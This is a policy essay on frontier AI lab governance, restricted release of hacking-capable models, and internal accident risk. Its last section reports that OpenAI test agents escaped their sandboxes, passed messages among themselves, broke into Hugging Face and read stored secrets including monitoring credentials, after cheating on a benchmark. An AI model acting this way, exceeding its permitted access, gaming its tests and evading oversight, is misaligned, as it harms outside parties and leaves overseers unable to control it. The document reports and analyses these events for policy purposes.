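The foundation's independence is weaker than its powers. At the restructuring, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that within a year the foundation have a second director who does not sit on the commercial board. OpenAI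 appears to have met it in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer. The memorandum names Kolter as chair of the committee only at the time of the restructuring, so the other foundation directors could presumably replace him. They would have to notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but apparently not before changing its chair.

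There is some evidence that OpenAI's safety committee uses its powers. In October 2025 a critic named Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The following spring Kolter testified in court that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had also delayed releases on many other occasions. Kolter reported no pushback. Perhaps OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or perhaps the delays were short and did little harm to the business. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the dates and reasons, and only a delay that seriously hurt the business would show that the committee can hold the company to a decision that harms it.

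Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts that part-time directors can do this job without help. By September it had found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although the foundation had hired people to give away money. The group also could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible for the break-in, so during that week nobody at the company could have told the committee.

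Unlike an ordinary corporate promise, the 2025 terms can be enforced by someone outside the company. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and it pays for the experts who advise the attorney general on the change. The attorney general could still agree to weaker terms. One observer, who said Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask for weaker terms if its structure got in the way of selling shares to the public.

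### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, asked a court to remove Altman, which the 2023 board had failed to do. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business. According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk also wanted the court to remove Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and its investor Microsoft pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit.

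On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. Musk announced that he would appeal, The Free Press Journal reported. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when he should have sued is a question of fact, which appeal courts are reluctant to revisit.

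The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk was also an awkward plaintiff because he owns a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout that he was suing to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping that courts will discipline a lab's leaders, since few people have both the standing to sue and the money for a trial like this one, though the attorneys general have more lasting powers. The trial did produce Kolter's testimony, the best public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee has ever delayed anything.

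### Anthropic after its share offering

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI, but its directors have a looser duty because they may consider money in a safety decision, which OpenAI's directors may not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share offering it completed in November, states that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

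Balancing duties are also hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over them, and directors are protected if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not wholly unreasonable. Listing the company has made it easier to sue. In a private company, those suing must hold 2 percent of the shares, but in a listed one $2 million worth is enough, which is a minute fraction of Anthropic's shares.

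Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public's interests but don't answer to the public. Anthropic created the trust because of this weakness. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, who together could dismiss the chief executive.

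Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 there were four: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters more for judging a technical dispute between the company's researchers and its executives than for noticing that a chief executive has stopped being honest with the board.

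The offering also gave a special share to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries no right to profits but has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic's stated reason for the share is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan.

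The trust picks most of the board, and the founders win almost every other vote. This arrangement works as a check only if the trust keeps its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had still not named a successor five months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties, except where he had a conflict of interest. Amodei's side could therefore have won a vote on an ordinary decision, such as whether to release a model, even if every director chosen by the trust opposed him. It is odd that the trust waited, since it could have ended this at any time by appointing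 someone.

Anthropic's trustees can't stop a training run or a release directly. The company states in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They must act through the directors, and it isn't clear that executives have to bring a release to the directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen "any explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board on such a decision. The trust does have a right to advance notice of certain events, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. An earlier version of the company's certificate of incorporation set the notice for a share transfer of that size at five days, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.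 That is enough time to call a meeting but hardly enough to find and appoint new directors.

The hardest thing to establish is who can get rid of the trust. Anthropic's lawyers described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this arrangement and argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Reports put the required majority at 85 percent. The certificate of incorporation contains no such mechanism, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

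Mowshowitz read the whole prospectus and concluded instead that, after the offering, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees now have their own class of shares, which vote only on a limited set of matters. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could achieve something similar by voting, provided the founders agreed. Investors have lost influence, since the founders' share of the general vote leaves everyone else with 49.9 percent. This eases concerns about commercial pressure but does little to address concerns about the founders.

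Nothing comparable to Kolter's testimony has emerged about Anthropic. Trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release of Mythos Preview, but the company's leaders wanted it too, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if the two disagreed. A paper described by Fortune in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, and it may be right about the design of the board. But OpenAI's committee has an explicit power to halt a release, two known uses of that power and an outside enforcer, while Anthropic's trust has none of these.

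### Where one person or a parent company decides

The questions are easier to answer at other frontier labs. Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes that give him a majority at Meta, so if the board dismissed him, he could replace the directors and get his job back. He did not need anyone else's consent when Meta moved away from open releases in 2026. Musk has similar control over xAI, which merged with SpaceX. He founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but that legal form was a weak restraint on him because he could discard it. The company dropped the status in 2024, according to a 2025 CNBC report.

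Google DeepMind instead has an owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, whose managers could replace the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, or overrule him on a release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had turned them down. Alphabet's managers owe their main duty to its shareholders, and Google's two founders hold about half the shareholder votes. The threat of removal makes a leader more careful only about what the people who can remove him care about. If Hassabis wanted to hold back a profitable model out of caution, Alphabet's power over him would make that harder.

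That example suggests that a strong leader is a protection when investors, customers or a parent company press for a risk, because a leader they can't dismiss is free to refuse. Anthropic's founders gave up revenue when they restricted Mythos Preview, and shareholders able to vote them out would have found that harder to forgive. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they will keep control however much they give away because their special share carries votes but no money. The people deciding will therefore have less to gain from a profitable but dangerous release than ordinary owners would.

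The same insulation becomes dangerous if the pressure comes from the leader. Founders may want to be first, or may be so sure of their own good intentions that they discount warnings, and giving away their shares changes neither. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and the company believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Founders who hold that belief could take large risks without being greedy. Sharing control among seven people reduces the danger that one of them behaves erratically, but not the danger that all seven make the same mistake, because they left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since.

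A founder's strength is also a poor guide to how a lab will be governed after the founder leaves. At Anthropic, the special share lapses once too few founders remain. Public shareholders then gain control of the general vote, while the trust keeps its majority of the board. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the initial ones. The trust may therefore matter most in ten years' time, when the founders have left and nobody can rely on their integrity, but that could be too late if AI develops as fast as the founders expect.

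Investors are unlikely to resist founder control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, which can let founders keep voting control, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Such companies have also outperformed comparable stocks since 1980. Any check on a lab's founders will therefore probably have to come from regulators or the company's own rules.

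### How competitors enter the text of a promise

The replacement argument has affected written commitments most directly. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Later policies instead treat a competitor's progress as a reason to do less on safety.

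| Document | What a competitor does | What happens to the lab's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | A competitor has, or will soon have, a similarly capable model | Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies |

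OpenAI has never announced that anyone has met the Charter's condition, and it probably never will have to, because it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. The California memorandum requires the commercial company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use, which keeps the pledge public but doesn't explain how anyone would carry it out. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the pledge and to describe its preparations. Stopping now would affect thousands of employees, customer contracts and billions of dollars of investment, so a company that meant to keep the pledge would need to have planned for it.

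The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, lets the company lower its requirements in response to a competitor's release only under certain conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions stop the company from using a rumour about a rival as an excuse. But an open-weight model easily meets the first condition, since anyone can confirm that it exists, and copies of it run without the developer's filters or monitoring. If GLM-5.3 is as capable of hacking as Anthropic's researchers found, it is close to the kind of release that OpenAI had in mind. And being more protective than the competitor is a low standard when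 the competitor's safeguards can be removed with some fine-tuning.

Anthropic's clause depends on whether the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It may seldom have such evidence, because open-weight models are a few months behind and other closed labs are closer still. In that case the promise, though real, would almost never apply. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic describes slowing frontier development as a task for the whole industry and embedded evaluators as the only part of its plan it will carry out alone.

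These clauses show that competitors can weaken lab governance before any board meets. Governance still matters, though, because both companies keep rules that bind them whatever competitors do. At OpenAI, for example, the safety committee can halt a release, and directors must leave profit out of safety decisions. A director who wanted to loosen a safeguard because of an open-weight rival would still have to argue that this served the mission, not just that the company was losing sales.

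Whether a lab follows its own policy is a separate question, and OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework only in part. The company had promised to update the framework before any model reached the highest danger level, "critical", because the document didn't yet describe the safeguards such a model would need. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities while the April 2025 version, which lacked those safeguards, was still in force. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising protections when it already needed them. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation, as the policy envisaged, and announced in August that it would rewrite the document.

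Labs' legally enforceable promises tend to be weaker than their voluntary ones. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and with European rules. It leaves out the commitment in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop further development at critical capability. It also mostly covers models in outside use, whereas the older policy covers internal deployment too. On outside testing, it says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Because a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less, regulators who want stronger commitments may have to specify some of the content themselves.

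### Evaluators inside the labs

A board can't oversee executives well without good information, and most of its information comes from those executives. In the autumn of 2026 both companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

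OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree to a delay, and a warning about a model is much less useful after the release than before it.

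Redactions can change what readers conclude. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2026, it wrote that examples missing from the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned that something important was missing, though not what it was. Any access agreement should at least let evaluators say publicly when a fact they can't reveal would change readers' conclusions.

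The comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of the labs look stronger than it is. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or order it to change course, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR can only publish its findings, and it has access because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator may be more like an auditor. A company chooses and pays its auditor, but investors would be alarmed if the auditor publicly refused to approve the accounts. Evaluators could gain similar influence if customers, insurers or regulators came to expect their reports. As announced, neither company's terms give evaluators a right to take concerns directly to the trust or the foundation, the bodies that could act on them.

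Outsiders can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but they can't see how its developer trained it, what the developer's staff do with stronger unreleased models, or whether anyone inside objected. Embedded evaluators can begin to answer those questions at the closed labs.

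## Whether withholding a dangerous model helps if an open one follows

Even if a board can make a lab withhold a model, an open model may soon replace it. This replacement argument is hardest to answer when the concern is misuse by outsiders. The usual reply is that defenders can do something useful before an open model catches up. The events of 2026 give some evidence about whether they did.

### How restricted release should work

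In a restricted release, a lab gives a model only to selected users, usually defenders or vetted researchers, before or instead of releasing it to the public. If the model is good at hacking, those users run it on important software, fix the flaws it finds and send out updates. When a model of similar ability later becomes available without safeguards, attackers who run it on the same software should find fewer flaws to exploit.

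AISI calls the interval preparation time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She expects dangerous capabilities to spread as the cost of reproducing them falls, and she thinks that preventing this indefinitely would take heavy-handed controls. But a capability appears first in a few expensive models, which gives everyone else advance notice. Toner wants governments and companies to use that time to build defences, because the buffer is worth very little if they don't.

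Restricted release also relies on the assumption that a model of a given skill can find only so many flaws in a program. If so, defenders can run the model until it stops finding new ones, and an attacker with an equally good model will then find few or none. But if a program has so many flaws that every search turns up different ones, fixing a few hundred barely helps. Programmers also keep writing new code, which brings new flaws.

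The delay before an open model follows also has to be long enough for someone to find the flaw, the developer to publish a fix and users to install it. Users are unprotected until they install the fix, and they are especially at risk once it is published, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, reportedly with its trustees' encouragement, gave it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May, roughly 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump in hacking ability that April, and OpenAI had a similar programme for defenders called Daybreak. Anthropic's restraint would have given defenders much less time if its closest competitor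 had released such a model without safeguards.

The clearest results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. The model was not the only reason for the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says its engineers had also become much better at steering such models and filtering out false leads.

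Mozilla could fix bugs about as fast as it found them, but across Glasswing as a whole, bugs were found faster than they were fixed. By custom, someone who reports a flaw gives the developer up to 90 days to publish a fix before making the flaw public. For a flaw reported on 22 May, the 90 days ended on 20 August. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so a developer who used the full period left users eight days to install the update before then.

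By December, Anthropic had still not given the public an unguarded model of this kind, but it had changed how it restricted access. In November it released one underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models.

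### How soon an open model matched it

The test results mostly support the view of Fasano and colleagues that GLM-5.3 can attack software much as Mythos Preview could. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On the test of 41 Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 scored only three points below Mythos Preview, though different testers ran the two models, possibly with different set-ups.

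On these measures an open model had nearly matched Mythos Preview in under five months. Longer attacks were harder for GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

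The closed models had also improved, and by August the best was more than 20 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on the Chrome test. Each stronger model that a lab restricts gives defenders a new period when only they can look for the flaws that weaker models miss. Defenders can therefore stay a few months ahead for as long as the lag lasts, although in the replacement argument withholding is usually treated as a single delay that ends when the open model arrives.

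An open-weight developer may also hold back some of what a closed lab withholds. Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), and it published the weights the following month. Nobody outside the company seems to have measured how much ability it removed. Someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in, but that would probably take more skill and data than training a model to stop refusing requests. The announcement is still some evidence against the sceptic's assumption that some follower will always release whatever a careful lab holds back.

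### What attackers can do with a published fix

Firefox received about the best preparation of any program, but attackers could still have broken into it that autumn. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so outsiders can see fixes before the update containing them goes out.

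Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so an attacker starting from nothing might have paid well over $1,000. No company that hosted the model, including Z.AI, blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

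Mythos Preview had shown the same kind of ability earlier. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, it built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Epoch counted vulnerable releases and Anthropic counted individual fixes, so the success rates aren't comparable. But by the autumn, anyone who could afford the compute had access to an ability that Anthropic had kept from the public in the spring.

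Mozilla's search for flaws with Mythos Preview may still have been useful despite the Epoch study's findings. The attacks on the newest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla had either missed or introduced after its search. Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Removing either flaw can stop an attack that needs both, so finding flaws in advance helps even when some are missed. Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed, though the researchers warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

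Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that may still be too slow when an attack takes a day or two to build. Software companies could therefore use some of the preparation time to change how they release updates, though a lab can only warn them and give them the model, not force them to change.

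### Whether defenders are too slow

Most organisations are slower than Mozilla. The security firm Dream observed an attacker who turned a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in nine hours and then aimed it at government customers. Hido Cohen, Dream's head of cyber research, said in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that this is "faster than most patch approval processes even convene". Experts told Axios that AI should eventually favour defenders, because it could find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but they expected attackers to benefit first, over the next two to three years. Five months of preparation covers at most about a fifth of that period.

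The 90-day custom may also have to end. It assumes that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it. The security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks this is no longer true, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If many people run similar models on the same code, several will probably find the same flaw, and one of them may be a criminal.

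An emergency of this kind hit much of the web in October 2026, after security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and found two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers published emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days after the fixes came out, the only successful attacks SC Media UK reported were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.

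In this case, defenders found the flaws first and apparently avoided a disaster, but only by taking extreme measures. The flaws had remained through six months in which Anthropic and OpenAI were giving defenders early access to their models. One of the most widely used pieces of software in the world still had critical flaws when open models that could exploit such flaws were already available.

Attackers have taken an interest in open models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant said people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. But by 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to that model, according to Nathan Lambert, whom Blog Donweb cites. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. A month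 is a short time, though. An attacker who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with a provider, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

The absence of known attacks doesn't clearly support either side. Hacking models may do little harm even in criminals' hands, in which case Anthropic gained little by withholding one. Or defenders may have fixed the most valuable flaws before criminals had such models. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A comparison between software that Glasswing partners maintain and similar software that they don't would help most.

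### Defenders outside the programme

Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders who haven't been approved to use it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that defenders had been denied Mythos while attackers could get an open model nearly as good. He expected criminals to start renting out hosted copies of open models, much as they already trade in malware and stolen passwords.

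Excluded organisations still get some protection from fixes made by those with access to Mythos Preview. Firefox's 200 million users, for example, benefit from Mozilla's fixes, and a hospital benefits similarly if its suppliers took part in Glasswing. But a company that writes its own software, or relies on a small volunteer project, may get no protection. Saxe's objection is strong for these groups, though it supports quickly widening the list of organisations with access more than releasing the model to everyone on the first day.

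Open models can fill some of the gap. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says this could be a cheaper way for companies to check their systems. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that some of the flaws Z.AI reported finding were about 40 years old. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 a task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6, a saving that is also available to attackers.

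Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defense when OpenAI's models breached it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He observes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

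Delangue is right that the same knowledge can protect many people, since one fix can go to every user, though Papadatos is right about how long that takes. SaferAI's own tests also give Delangue some support. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Someone investigating a real attack might meet the same refusals and then need either an open model or registered access to a closed one. A lab that approves defenders slowly gives them a good reason to want open models.

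### What a few months buy in biology

A lag may help much less against biological attacks. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that an attack could be quick but defence would take years, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and manufacturing enough doses and vaccinating people took much longer. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months would be too short even to get a vaccine authorised.

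A defender with a hacking model can find a specific flaw, fix it once and distribute the fix almost for free, but nobody can do that for human bodies. A lab could give vaccine researchers early access to a biology model, but they wouldn't know which virus to prepare for, and any product would still need trials and factories. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time for a drug to get through regulators at seven to eight years, and suggests that faster approvals might help biodefence.

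Some biological defences are quicker. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, and governments can stockpile masks or monitor waste water for new diseases. A few months might be enough to tighten screening rules or order supplies. But in biology most of the benefit of withholding comes from the delay, because people outside the lab can't misuse a capability they don't have. Most of that protection ends when an unguarded equivalent comes out, whereas software flaws that defenders have already fixed stay fixed.

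The sceptic's case is stronger in biology than in hacking in one respect, because withholding a model gives less lasting protection. But the stakes are far higher, so even a short delay could matter a great deal, and the follower's decision whether to publish matters more. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. This doesn't show that it could help a novice make a weapon, since many such tasks are ordinary science and a weapon also takes laboratory work. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" those of hacking.

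The safety tests Amodei wants would cover four dangers, including hacking and biological weapons, and governments could block the release of a model that failed. In his July statement, he also mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on new training methods that might make open models safer. If developers could leave dangerous biological knowledge out of a model while keeping it useful for medicine, they could publish its weights without releasing that knowledge.

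### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should rely mainly on resilience, its ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever has the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping AI in a few hands is hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it concentrates power in the companies or governments that hold it. They also consider this approach brittle, because a country that relied on it would have few other defences if a powerful model leaked.

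Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits to a model's own safeguards. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, because the text looks much the same. They would put more effort into spam filters and browser warnings, which have a better chance of catching the theft. They expect AI to help defenders in software, as earlier automatic bug-finding tools did, because developers can test their code before they release it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) imagines a later stage, in which organisations use AI to repair the software they run without waiting for the vendor.

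The events of 2026 seem to support the brittleness argument. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic to keep abilities like those of Mythos Preview from criminals would have been unprotected from 28 August onward. But resilience takes time to build, and the experts who spoke to Axios expected defenders to lag for two to three years. Restricted release can give defenders some of that time. It also gives them early access to a powerful tool, which helps build resilience. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists resilience as one of seven areas for government action, alongside managing the risks of the models themselves.

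Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about power is harder to answer. In December the leading labs still decided which organisations could use their strongest hacking models, and a company they turned down would have had few alternatives beyond a weaker open model. Outside oversight of these decisions and a fixed date for reviewing each restriction would help.

In biology, resilience requires laboratories, factories and stockpiles, and governments will pay for most of them. Governments can't start early unless someone tells them what a new model can do. If an AI lab withheld a dangerous model without saying why, it would still delay misuse by a few months, but governments wouldn't get the warning that makes Toner's buffer useful.

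## Accidents and abuses of power inside the lab

A criminal who wants a hacking model can choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so one lab's caution protects people only until a similar open model appears. The risk of accidents inside labs, by contrast, adds up across labs. Each lab that trains powerful models has some chance of losing control of one, and preventing an accident at one lab doesn't cause one at another.

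Suppose, for illustration, that five labs each have a 4 percent chance of a serious accident each year and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5 percent. If one lab cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the total falls to about 15.9 percent, so most of that lab's three-point reduction carries over to the total. An open-weight model released four months later doesn't cancel this benefit, though the people who run it may have accidents of their own.

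### Why so much of the danger is internal

The strongest models exist inside labs before anyone else can use them, and some are never released. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one it called Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models the company had on that date, assesses the danger from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic thinks misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain situations is much more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use.

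An internal model may write the company's code, work on its security or help train its successors, so a fault in it could carry over into later models. Labs also switch off some safeguards during testing to find out what a model can do. All of this happens before outsiders can download a copy, and a later copy can't undo any harm already done.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented accident of this kind happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Many copies of the model, called agents, worked on separate tasks in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, which were supposed to keep the agents off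 the internet and apart from one another.

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They left messages for each other on a shared internal system, found a way onto the internet and began looking for answers in other companies' systems. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

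Nobody had told the agents to do this, and it gained them nothing. Most already had the correct answer from earlier cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Some of the agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. One recognised that it was about to attack an outside company without permission and held back until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Training can evidently make models somewhat reluctant to do harm, but that agent was very easily persuaded.

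OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team noticed them exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later had to deal with it didn't learn how significant this was. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests, but the agents were in contact again by 8 July.

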